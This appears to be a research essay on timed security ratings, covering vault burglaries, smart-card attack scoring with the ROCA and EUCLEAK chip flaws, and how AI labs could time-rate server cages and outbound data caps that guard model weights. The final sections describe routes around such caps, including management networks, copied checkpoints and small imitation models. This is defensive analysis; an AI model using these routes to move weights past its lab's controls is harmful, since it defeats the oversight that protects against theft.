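Officials have confirmed only one failure, the ignored alarm. The wall may also have been an unrated part of the enclosure, but there is no public evidence either way.

### Gelsenkirchen

Police and firefighters responded to the first alarm at a savings bank in Gelsenkirchen, western Germany, but found no sign of damage. *The spectacular multimillion-euro heist nobody noticed*, an unofficial copy of a BBC report, says that the fire brigade and a security firm received a fire alarm from the bank just after 6 a.m. on Saturday 27 December 2025, and that police and 20 firefighters arrived at 6.15. Officials think the responders may have come close to catching the burglars, who hadn't yet reached the vault.

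Two weeks later, police and the state interior minister, Herbert Reul, said somebody had manipulated an emergency exit so that it could be opened from the car park (Hallam, 2026, *Germany*). They said the thieves drilled a hole 40 cm across into the vault and forced almost all of its 3,256 safe-deposit boxes. According to them, the bank's computers recorded the first opening at 10.45 a.m. that Saturday and the last at 2.44 p.m.

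Police wouldn't say whether the thieves had opened all the boxes in those four hours. If they opened about 3,100 in that time, they forced one every five seconds on average. That would take several people and a very fast method, so the system may well have stopped recording while they were still opening boxes.

Nobody discovered the burglary until another fire alarm went off shortly before 4 a.m. on Monday (Blackburn, 2025, *Thieves drill into German bank vault and steal millions*), nearly 46 hours after police and firefighters first visited. The rule that delay must exceed response time assumes that responders recognize an attack when they arrive. Here they arrived within about 15 minutes but left without recognizing it, so the thieves had the rest of the weekend.

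The intruder alarms also failed to stop the thieves. Reul said it was unclear whether they had been switched off, were faulty or had been bypassed some other way. The bank's head, Michael Klotz, said that the branch met recognized technological standards and that the thieves had evaded "multiple independent security mechanisms". It would be surprising for truly independent mechanisms to all fail on the same weekend, so a shared weakness is more likely. Inside help would be one example, but Reul said there were no firm grounds to suspect it.

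These reports don't give a rating for the vault, and Klotz's statement doesn't name a standard. The court cases may reveal more, since customers are suing the bank, some for as much as €390,000. According to n-tv's *Prozesse um Sparkassen-Einbruch mit Millionenbeute vorerst ausgesetzt* (2026), the court suspended the first cases in July 2026 because it wants an expert report on how well the boxes were protected.

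Investigators now put the possible loss at about €150 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Sparkassen-Einbrecher machten etwa 150 Millionen Euro Beute* (2026). The bank insured each box for up to €10,300, or less than €34 million for the whole vault. It didn't know what the boxes held, so it couldn't properly use insurers' scales to choose a grade of protection.

### Around the door

Thieves emptied about 650 boxes in a third vault, in Norderstedt near Hamburg, on a weekend in August 2021. They drilled through its ceiling and were still at large five years later, according to RTL's *Nach Haspa-Millionencoup* (2026).

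Blaze writes that most successful forced attacks breach an unprotected side of the container rather than the door. Even professionals may do this when a vault door fails and won't open, because making a large hole in the side of the building can be cheaper than attacking the door.

The wall in Gelsenkirchen and the ceiling in Norderstedt may still have been rated. The European test for diamond core drills is optional, so either surface could have had a certificate that didn't cover the drill, in which case the test excluded the attack. Or the rating may have covered the drill, and the surface may have resisted for the full time. An owner who had the certificate and knew how long the drilling took could tell these cases apart, but the public can't, so it would be wrong to treat these thefts as proof that rated walls fail.

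### Holding for the rated time

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a barrier that held for its rated time and then gave way. Identifying one would require published information on both the barrier's rating and how long the thieves spent on it.

The Louvre theft in Paris on 19 October 2025 may be the closest example of a certified barrier being defeated. Thieves entered through an upper window during opening hours, cut into display cases with power tools, and left within about eight minutes. Alarms sounded, but police didn't arrive in time to stop them. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, valued the stolen jewels at €88 million. Without ratings for the window and the cases, it's impossible to tell whether they lasted as long as they should have.

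Suppose a TL-30 safe gives way after 45 minutes of continuous cutting and the police arrive after an hour. The safe lasted longer than the 30 minutes its rating required, and the mistake was to pair it with a one-hour response. A news report would probably still say that burglars had defeated a certified safe.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Successful attacks are much more likely to become known than failed ones. Suppose thieves attack 100 vaults and get into 20. All 20 burglaries make the news because customers have lost their property, but only 4 of the 80 failures do. Someone who relied on news reports would count 20 successes in 24 attacks, or 83%, when the true rate was 20%.

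The German police figures on cash machines avoid part of this problem because they include failed attacks. The vault cases have no matching count of failed attacks, so they can't show how often any grade of wall or door fails.

The famous cases are also unusual successes. Thieves who have a whole holiday weekend can empty hundreds or thousands of boxes, and a loss that large attracts attention. If guards interrupt a gang after ten minutes of drilling, the attempt may get only a short item in a local newspaper. Missed alarms will therefore be more common among well-known thefts than among attacks on vaults in general.

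Lock research has a similar bias, because a researcher who spends six months failing to open a high-security lock usually has no conference talk to give. The 2016 abstract mentions "several" UL-listed locks and the recovery of codes from two models, but not the results for the others. Blaze's remark that some Group 2 locks resist manipulation is a rare published report of failure. Blaze also notes that a GSA container with no forced-entry rating may take an hour or more to open in the field, a result that is also unlikely to make the news.

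Some successful attacks also go unreported. A company may not want to admit a theft, a researcher may withhold a finding after a legal threat, and an owner won't know that a spy opened a container if the spy left no trace. Because burglars' failures mostly go unreported, known cases make barriers look weaker against burglars than they are, but may overstate how well barriers resist spies.

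## Timed attack ratings for computer hardware

Laboratories can time an attack on a safe because every attacker has to get through the same steel, but most computer protections fail in other ways. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* why the work factor, an idea from physical security, applies only imperfectly to computer systems.

The owner of a four-letter password can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, because the attacker has to try one password after another. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one guess every five seconds needs up to about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

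Many computer protections cannot be broken by direct attack, however long the attacker keeps trying. If a computer correctly enforces a rule that a program may read only its own part of memory, the attacker can only wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the rule's implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long that would take. A safe can also have an overlooked weakness, but a burglar who doesn't find it can still cut through eventually. In a computer, the mistake may be the only way in, so the work factor depends almost entirely on the search.

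They had similar doubts about relying on signs of a break-in. Breaking into a flimsy cabinet secured by an unbreakable padlock leaves damage, but a clever intruder can erase a computer's records of tampering, so a computer break-in can easily be surreptitious.

### Points for attacking a chip

The closest thing to a time rating for computer hardware is the attack potential score in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Laboratories carry out the evaluations, and certification bodies issue the certificates.

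Smart cards and similar chips have their own scoring table. These chips hold secret keys in bank cards, passports and computers, and must protect the keys even from someone who has bought or stolen the chip. One reason for the separate table, according to the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI, is that powerful attacks on smart cards aren't necessarily expensive.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the current points in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Like European resistance units, the points combine time with the difficulty of obtaining and using equipment. But each factor has two scores, one for finding an attack and one for repeating it on another copy of the chip.

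| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
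| Samples | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialized 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (finding only) |

As a guide, standard equipment costs up to €10,000 and specialized equipment up to €200,000. Restricted knowledge is information the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement. Special test samples are chips on which the laboratory can switch off some protections or already knows a secret. They speed up the work, but a real attacker would have to steal them or work without them. The laboratory therefore scores the attack with and without them and normally uses the lower total.

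The sum of the two scores gives the rating:

| Total points | Attackers the chip resists |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

The easiest attack determines a chip's rating. A chip at AVA_VAN.5, the highest of the five levels of vulnerability assessment, must resist attackers with high potential, so every practical attack on it must score at least 31.

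Nobody can convert a score of 31 points into hours, because time contributes at most 16 points and the time brackets are wide. Repeating an attack in eight days earns the same score as repeating it in 25. A buyer therefore learns roughly what kind of attacker the chip should resist, but not how long it should hold out.

An attack also scores points for requiring secret information. Suppose the easiest attack on a chip scores 33, including 4 because it requires sensitive design information. If that information leaks, the score falls to 29 and the chip's rating falls from High to Moderate, though the chip hasn't changed. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers not to depend on secrecy, partly because nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

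### What the laboratory does

ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three man-months. The laboratory can still award points for an attack that takes longer, because it scores the estimated time of the whole attack, not the time its staff spent. If the staff recover part of a key, they can estimate the work needed to recover the rest. They also often estimate how long it would take to repeat the attack, without carrying it out. A safe's rating, by contrast, depends on the minutes a timekeeper recorded.

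The maker can challenge the laboratory's score before certification. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. A challenge may correct mistakes, but it also lets the maker argue for a higher score.

ENISA partly considers how quickly the owner can respond. If a card holds only its own keys, and the issuer deactivates them within days of a reported loss, a week-long attack is impractical. Under the table, such an attack is no reason to lower a High rating. If the card holds keys for a whole system, even a year-long attack could be worthwhile. This is the same comparison of delay with response time that guards use, and it also fails if nobody notices the theft.

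### One attack, scored

Suppose a laboratory discovers that it can work out a card's secret key by measuring signals the card gives off, then writes instructions that a second attacker could follow.

| Factor | Finding | Points | Repeating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks | 5 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | None beyond the instructions | 0 |
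| Samples | 40 cards | 2 | One card | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **10** |

The attack scores 27 points, so the card can be rated no higher than Moderate. If somebody then writes software that cuts the repeat attack to half an hour on standard equipment, the repeat score falls from 10 to 4. The total becomes 21, and the card drops to Enhanced-Basic.

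Attacks with the same total can also differ greatly in risk. One attack might score 27 for finding and 4 for repeating, while another scores 15 and 16. Both total 31, which is consistent with a High rating. Once somebody publishes the first attack, a moderately skilled person with cheap equipment can break any copy of the chip in under an hour. The second might still take an expert more than a month per copy. Someone who protects thousands of identical chips would want to see the two scores separately.

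### Why repeating matters

A burglar who has cut open one safe has to cut through just as much steel to open the next. A flaw in a chip's design is in every copy, and most of the effort of finding it doesn't have to be repeated. If finding an attack takes *F* days and each repetition takes *r* days, breaking *N* chips takes

*F* + *N* × *r*

days. With 400 days to find the attack and one day to repeat it, the first chip takes 401 days, but a thousand take 1,400, or 1.4 days each. Safes with electronic locks can have the same problem, as the SecuRam research showed.

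The general Common Criteria method doesn't separate the two phases. ENISA explains that users of smart-card certificates need the distinction to manage their risks, because an attack becomes much easier once instructions are on the internet. ENISA assumes that the person who finds the attack passes on everything useful, though it concedes that rival criminal groups might not. This is a sensible worst case for a certificate, because the owner can't control what others publish.

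In the extreme case, all copies share one master key. An attacker who extracts it from one chip doesn't need to attack the others, so ENISA awards no points for repeating the attack. The chip must then earn all 31 points from the difficulty of finding the attack. The maximum for finding is 6 + 7 + 6 + 3 + 7 = 29, unless the attack requires special samples or knowledge confined to a few individuals, or the chip gets extra points for a tough casing. Almost any practical way of extracting such a key therefore rules out a High rating.

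### ROCA

Two flaws in chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer, show how certificates have held up. The first, ROCA, became public in 2017. It was in the software library that the chips used to generate keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. Each RSA key pair has a public key and a secret key, and nobody should be able to work out the secret key from the public one. An attacker with enough computing time could do this for keys generated by Infineon's library.

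According to Entrust's *Impact of ROCA on SSL* (2017), the flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, so evaluators had missed it for about five years or more. There seems to be no public count of the evaluations involved. The security company RSA's commentary *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) notes that the chip and its built-in software were certified at evaluation assurance level (EAL) 5+. The level indicates how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product.

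An attacker using ROCA doesn't need to touch the chip, so its defences against physical attack make no difference. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reports that soon after the announcement, other researchers found a method that needed less computing time. A certificate issued before either discovery could not have reflected them.

The discoverers told Infineon in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Their page on the flaw, CRoCS's *ROCA*, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that had released updates or guidance. Estonia had used the chips in its national identity cards. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates for them nationwide, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials had found no sign of identity theft, but a mistake in a supplier's library had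 put the country's cards at risk.

### EUCLEAK

The second flaw lasted longer. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how someone who holds an affected Infineon chip for a few minutes can record its electromagnetic signals and later work out a secret key. Roche, a researcher at the French company NinjaLab, demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when logging in to websites. An attacker with the secret key can make a working copy of the device for one of the owner's accounts.

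Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations over 14 years, not counting nearly 30 smaller reviews after product changes. Most were at the highest level, AVA_VAN.5. The evaluations of Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many computers, were one level lower.

Finding the attack took Roche about two years, with long pauses. Repeating it takes a few minutes with the device and about 24 hours of calculation. Roche thinks more engineering could reduce the calculation to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but considers it unnecessary.

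Applying ENISA's table to these figures gives a rough score of 24. Finding the attack earns 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. Roche first studied the flaw on a similar card that was cheap and on public sale, which adds perhaps 2 points for a substitute test sample. Repeating the attack earns 3 points for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total rises to 30 under the more generous assumptions that finding the attack takes more than four months and experts in several fields, and that each repetition takes an expert up to a week. Neither score is official, but even the higher one is below the 31 points that a High rating requires.

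The attack isn't easy to use against an individual. The thief may need the owner's password and has to open the device's plastic case. To avoid discovery, the thief must then repair the case and return the device, a step that Roche didn't study. If the owner doesn't notice, nobody will revoke the stolen key, so a rating that relies on quick reporting of lost cards would not help.

Even a published attack takes skill to reproduce. In late 2024 a client asked the security company NCC Group to duplicate EUCLEAK, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the work as "particularly crafty". ENISA's scoring assumes a complete set of instructions, which a research paper does not yet provide, though a specialist could turn the paper into one.

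### Why so many evaluations missed it

If the eighty evaluations had been independent, each with a one in twenty chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance of finding it was much lower than one in twenty, or the evaluations missed it for a common reason.

A common reason seems likely, because many of the certificates covered new versions of the same chips, and all but two of those on Roche's list came from a single body, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the calculation involved, and a published research paper had considered it safe as far as anyone knew. Laboratories that mainly checked for known attacks would have had little reason to look there. ENISA requires them to consider a catalogue of known attacks and encourages them to search for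 new ones, but they have only a few months for the whole chip.

As with safe tests, more evaluations help only if someone tries something different. Roche had more freedom than an evaluator, with no deadline and only one calculation to study. Roche abandoned the project in summer 2023, resumed it early the next year and finished within months. A laboratory with a fixed budget would probably have stopped for good.

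### What makers and certifiers did

Roche told the companies and the French and German authorities in April 2024, more than four months before publication. Their answers differed:

- **Infineon** neither clearly confirmed nor denied that all chips with its library had the flaw, but by July it had developed and tested a patch.
- **Yubico** acknowledged that all its YubiKey 5 devices were affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May.
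- **Feitian**, which made the card Roche studied first, replied that it had updated the product years earlier and that its current products were safe.
- **Swissbit**, another maker of login devices, announced in Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that older versions of its iShield Key 1 were affected. It put the severity at 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

New software did little for existing customers, because YubiKeys can't receive updates and, Roche writes, owners can't upgrade the library on most other affected chips either. Yubico called the risk low, and early reports suggested it was refusing to exchange devices for individuals, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Roche agreed that people should keep using the devices, since they still protect against fake websites that steal passwords, a far more common threat.

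heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the German certifier approved three Infineon TPM products with corrected software in 2024 and was still analysing others. The certifier had also established that German official documents don't use the affected combination of chip and library. Its spokesperson left it to manufacturers to inform their customers about possible updates. That is understandable, since the chips pass through long supply chains, but the owner of a finished product may never learn that the chip's certificate overstated its resistance to attack.

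### Changes under the EU scheme

The EU has since tightened its rules on how changes to a product or its threats affect its certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) took effect at the end of December 2025 and amends the EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC). It treats the repair of an exploitable flaw as a major change, which should lead to a new evaluation. If an unchanged product fails a reassessment prompted by new threats, the certification body should withdraw its certificate but may issue another with a different scope.

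The regulation's stated reasons mention neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK, so it would be wrong to call it a response to them. It addresses part of the problem, because a certificate should no longer remain valid after a failed reassessment. But somebody has to discover the flaw first, and the regulation doesn't give laboratories more time to search.

Requiring a new evaluation also delays certification of a corrected product. When Roche published, NinjaLab knew of no certification for Infineon's patched library. A buyer in that position can choose a certified product with a known flaw or a corrected one without a certificate. The new evaluation guards against a patch that introduces another mistake, but until it is finished, the certified version may be less secure than the patched one.

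The regulation also introduced the second version of ENISA's scoring document, which ENISA's page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists as the current version. The document's summary of changes covers access to the most closely held design information and a reference to another guide, but no new points or thresholds. The two scores are therefore still combined into a single total.

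Chips suit this kind of scoring because they do a few simple things and a laboratory can examine many identical samples. Larger software systems are harder to score. GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices, uses the smart-card method and is working on a way to rate software attacks. Its *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) lists the open problems, including how to examine a large amount of complex code in limited time and what to do when a laboratory finds a flaw but can't demonstrate an attack. Evaluators still can't reliably estimate how long it takes to find a mistake in software, half a century after Saltzer and Schroeder described the problem.

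## What an AI lab's security requirement could borrow

Two parts of an AI lab's defences are easier to time than its software: the physical barrier around the servers that hold the model weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave those servers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, points out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. Sending them over a slow enough connection would take months.

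### What current documents ask for

RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels for AI models, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. SL1 covers hobbyists, SL3 covers criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND lists controls for each level, some with times attached. At SL3, for example, guards search the premises for intruders about once an hour, and staff install critical updates on their own devices within two days. These times are for inspection and maintenance, and RAND doesn't specify at any level how long a door, a server rack or a network must resist attack.

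RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Without a time for each layer, a lab can't tell from the count how long an attacker would need to get through, and eight layers could take an afternoon or a month.

RAND's closest equivalent to a measurement is a table of expert estimates of how likely each type of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 methods against an ordinary technology company. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Timed tests could settle part of this disagreement.

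In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that labs can now build SL5 sites for running finished models by using strict partitions and one-way data links. These sites would need fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into a draft standard. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI labs. The current draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with up to $1 billion. Two years of full-time work by 1,000 people is about 4 million man-hours, or 200,000 times the 20 man-hours in GSA's test for surreptitious entry,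 so no laboratory could fully imitate that attacker in a test.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, describes 14 groups of threats and challenges and six groups of remedies. It leaves the site perimeter and the building to separate work. It mentions that high-security centres can limit the data rate at their gateways but doesn't suggest a rate.

| Document | Attacker | Times | Main content |
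|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Five types, from hobbyists to top state operations | Inspection intervals and example data limits | Controls for each level |
| Thiergart and colleagues | 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion | Alarm response of 5 or 15 minutes; a data limit with no figure | Controls for SL5 |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Criminals, spies, insiders and others, with no stated resources | None | Threats and controls |

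The labs' own commitments have also tended to name attackers or controls. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticizes two frameworks from 2025. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 doesn't cover criminal syndicates or insiders. Version 2 of OpenAI's committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Labs revise these documents, so the criticism may not apply to their current commitments.

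General security standards don't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys the most common ones and finds that they weren't designed for sites that train AI models. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres.

A lab can still put a time rating from EN 1627 or LPS 1175 in a building contract. A lab that builds in Europe should also check the requirements for each boundary in EN 50600-2-5, the European standard for data-centre security.

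### A response time without a delay

The SL5 draft takes its alarm response times from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which sets 5 minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage. A server can't run inside a locked container, so a working data hall seems closer to open storage. The draft doesn't specify which time applies to a data hall.

The draft also sets no matching delay for walls, doors or racks. It requires continuous walls, entrances with two interlocking doors, and rack enclosures that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. A lab could meet these requirements without knowing how long a rack would resist a crowbar.

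Sandia's method for comparing delay with response shows how much the guards' response time matters. Suppose a cage around the servers takes an average of 10 minutes to break into, and a vibration sensor raises the alarm at the first cut. If each time has the usual standard deviation of 30% of its mean, guards who take an average of 5 minutes to respond arrive in time in about 93% of attacks, compared with about 18% for guards who take 15 minutes.

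If the alarm works, the average delay has to be about 2.2 times the response time for guards to arrive in time in 95% of attacks. A 5-minute response therefore requires 11 minutes of delay, and a 15-minute response requires 33. The longest rating in LPS 1175 is 20 minutes, so a lab with a 15-minute response would need two barriers, faster guards or a specially tested cage.

A lab shouldn't count on much further delay once a thief can touch a server. A connection at 10 gigabits per second copies a terabyte in 13 minutes, and pulling out a drive takes seconds. Encryption should make a stolen drive useless without its key, but a running machine has to decrypt the weights somewhere to use them.

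Computers can respond much faster than guards. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that AI chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. If the cage alarm also triggered this erasure, the response might take a second instead of five minutes, and even a weak cage could provide enough delay. A false alarm would then interrupt expensive work, which is a strong reason to test the sensor as carefully as the cage.

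### The cap on outbound data

In the SL5 draft, the weights are kept in isolated parts of the network called weight enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. A thief who controls every computer inside an enclave still can't send data out faster than this limit.

If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *r* bits per second, copying them takes

*T* = 8*S* / *r*

seconds. One terabyte at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9 days.

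Thiergart and colleagues leave open what the cap should be, but RAND gives examples. At SL3, some kinds of access could release no more than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware would limit all continuous connections to 5% per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes could leave an isolated network per month, by any route.

For a one-terabyte model, these examples allow 10, 50 and 600 gigabytes a year, so the highest level has the loosest limit. The SL5 limit equals 5% a year only for a 12-terabyte model. SL5 also keeps the SL4 controls and requires several people to approve everything that leaves, so a lab at SL5 wouldn't necessarily be easier to steal from. But a limit in gigabytes protects small models less than large ones, which a percentage avoids.

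RAND's SL3 example has a similar inconsistency. In it, perhaps 50 researcher accounts could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the 1% limit for a one-terabyte model. A lab that adopted the quota without adding up the total across accounts would have a much weaker cap than it thought.

A cap also restricts the lab's own work. Language models produce text in tokens, or pieces of words, which average about 4.5 bytes in English. A cap of 1 megabit per second therefore allows about 28,000 tokens per second. RAND's 5% limit on a one-terabyte model works out to 12.7 kilobits, or about 350 tokens, per second. That may be enough for a small research team, but it couldn't support a popular chatbot.

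The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about this trade-off. Some thought rate limits were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The two groups may have been thinking of different uses. The SL5 draft suggests ways to save capacity, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

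### Smaller copies

An inexact copy of a model can still be useful to a thief. Labs often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight. Some models consist of many specialized parts, only a few of which process each token, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might have dangerous capabilities.

The table shows how these shortcuts affect copying time. Its last column uses RAND's 5% limit for a one-terabyte model.

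| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 16 bits each | 1,000 GB | 93 days | 9 days | 20 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 250 GB | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 6 days | 14 hours | 15 months |
| A separate small model | 20 GB | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours | 5 months |

RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. A lab with a one-terabyte model should therefore plan for 100 gigabytes, which takes 22 hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes 9 days, instead of the 93 days in the simple calculation.

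RAND warns that rate limits may stop being practical if models as small as the one in the last row become dangerous. A thief who controls the enclave's computers might also train a small imitation of the large model there and send that out instead.

A thief can also copy a model faster if several enclaves hold it. If four enclaves each have their own cap, a thief who gets into all of them can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in a quarter of the time. A lab therefore has to cap the total outflow across all its copies. That total should include physical media, which the SL5 draft allows for transfers above the cap. The media are encrypted, but a single drive can carry the whole model out in an afternoon.

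### When nobody notices the copying

Thiergart and colleagues write that the cap prevents theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". This is true only if copying takes longer than the weights stay valuable. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a year can send almost four terabytes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection, and RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

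A lab that reliably detects copying can compare the copying time with the time it needs to notice and disconnect, but a lab that doesn't trust its detection has to compare it with the useful life of the weights. Under RAND's tenfold discount, copying takes two years with the 5% limit and ten years with the 1% limit. Two years may be enough to protect a commercial lead, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when it is old.

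A vault wall doesn't help against thieves whom nobody notices, but the cap can still delay the stolen copy until it isn't worth much.

The bandwidth cap also slows a thief who tries to stay hidden. A thief who uses the entire cap leaves no room for the lab's own traffic, so somebody should soon notice. Using only a tenth of it is less conspicuous, but if the cap is 1 megabit per second, copying 100 gigabytes then takes 93 days instead of 9.

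The cap does little to protect a lab's research ideas. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A competitor with enough computing power could use those ideas to train its own model without stealing the weights.

### A sample requirement

The requirement below has the six parts of a timed test, plus a response time and an expiry date. It's for an imaginary lab with a one-terabyte model and guards who arrive within five minutes, and the figures are illustrative.

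| Part | Server cage | Data cap |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | A full-size cage from the contractor who will build the others, with its roof, floor and cable openings | The working gateway and all other routes out of the enclave, including backup and management networks |
| Team and knowledge | Two attackers with the drawings and a day to plan | Four outside specialists with the designs, the source code and administrator access inside the enclave, plus AI agents with a stated computing budget |
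| Tools | LPS 1175 kit F, no explosives or firearms | Any software, no physical changes to the hardware |
| Clock | Net working time | 30 calendar days |
| Success | A hand or tool reaches a server or its cables | More than 1.1 GB of test data leaves in any 24 hours |
| Label | 15 minutes, two attackers, kit F, all sides | 1.1 GB a day, or about 93 days for 100 GB, with the attacker already inside |
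| Response time to exceed | 5 minutes from the first cut | 30 days from the first stolen data to disconnection |
| Expiry | Three years, or sooner if the cage changes or thieves adopt better tools | Six months, or sooner if the network changes, the model gets smaller or much stronger AI agents appear |

The cage has to last 15 minutes because the earlier calculation gave a minimum of 11, and 15 is the next step in LPS 1175. An ordinary F15 certificate would not be enough, because a thief could reach a server through a much smaller gap than LPS 1175 testers usually have to make. The lab would have to ask for a special test that counts a gap of that smaller size as a successful attack.

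The cage rating also excludes armed assault, which RAND lists among the ways to steal weights. A lab worried about that kind of attack needs armed guards and a different test.

The data cap of 1.1 gigabytes a day equals 100 kilobits per second, or about 2,800 tokens per second. The copying time can be calculated from this rate, just as the time to guess a password can be calculated from the number of possibilities, so nobody needs to run a 93-day test. The testers spend their 30 days looking for a way around the cap.

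That search matters more than the calculation. IAPS warns that thieves could send weights out through the separate networks that administrators use to manage servers. If the testers found such a network with an open 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the time needed to send out 100 gigabytes would fall from 93 days to 13 minutes. The specimen must also include every copy of the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that checkpoints, which labs save during training so they can recover from a crash, are portable copies of the model.

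The data cap goes out of date sooner than the cage because software and networks change faster than steel. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from a software flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack has fallen steeply since 2018. A lab's certificate should therefore have an expiry date, even though European safe-makers can still use the old tool list.

### Who would run the test

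Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief can approve its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The history of safes suggests it provides little. GSA itself chooses the laboratory, which is a better model.

Some of the necessary tests already exist, but they aren't timed. At SL3, RAND asks for a well-funded outside team that receives the system's code and employees' credentials. At SL4, a team starts next to the weights and tries to get information out. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception and software flaws that the makers don't know about.

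These teams could record how long each attack took, how many people worked on it and which methods failed. This would add little to the cost of the exercise. The record should stay confidential, since thieves could use it to avoid the methods that failed. A regulator or insurer could see the full record, while the public could see only that a current certificate exists.

### No fixed list of tools

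A committee can list the saws and drills that a burglar might carry, but critics of timed ratings for computers can fairly say that any list of software attack tools would be out of date almost immediately, because an attacker can write new tools during the test.

A test can fix the attacker's starting position and budget. GSA does something similar in its surreptitious-entry tests, which limit only the weight of the testers' equipment. In the sample requirement, the team starts with administrator access inside the enclave, so nobody has to predict how a thief would get that access.

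This works well for the data cap because its job is simple. RAND suggests enforcing the cap with slow cables, which have no software to attack. The same approach works badly for an operating system with millions of lines of code. If one team fails to break into it in 30 days, a different team might still succeed on its first morning, so a lab shouldn't give its firewall a time rating based on such a test.

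### Flaws that attackers can reuse

RAND warns against judging security by the full cost of developing an attack, because a state that has found a flaw in common software can use it against many targets. If an attack on a web browser costs $500,000 to develop, a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

The remedy is to separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, as evaluators do for chips, and to plan for the second. The sample requirement goes further and assumes the attacker has already broken in. It counts only the time needed to move the data, which is about the same for the tenth theft as for the first.

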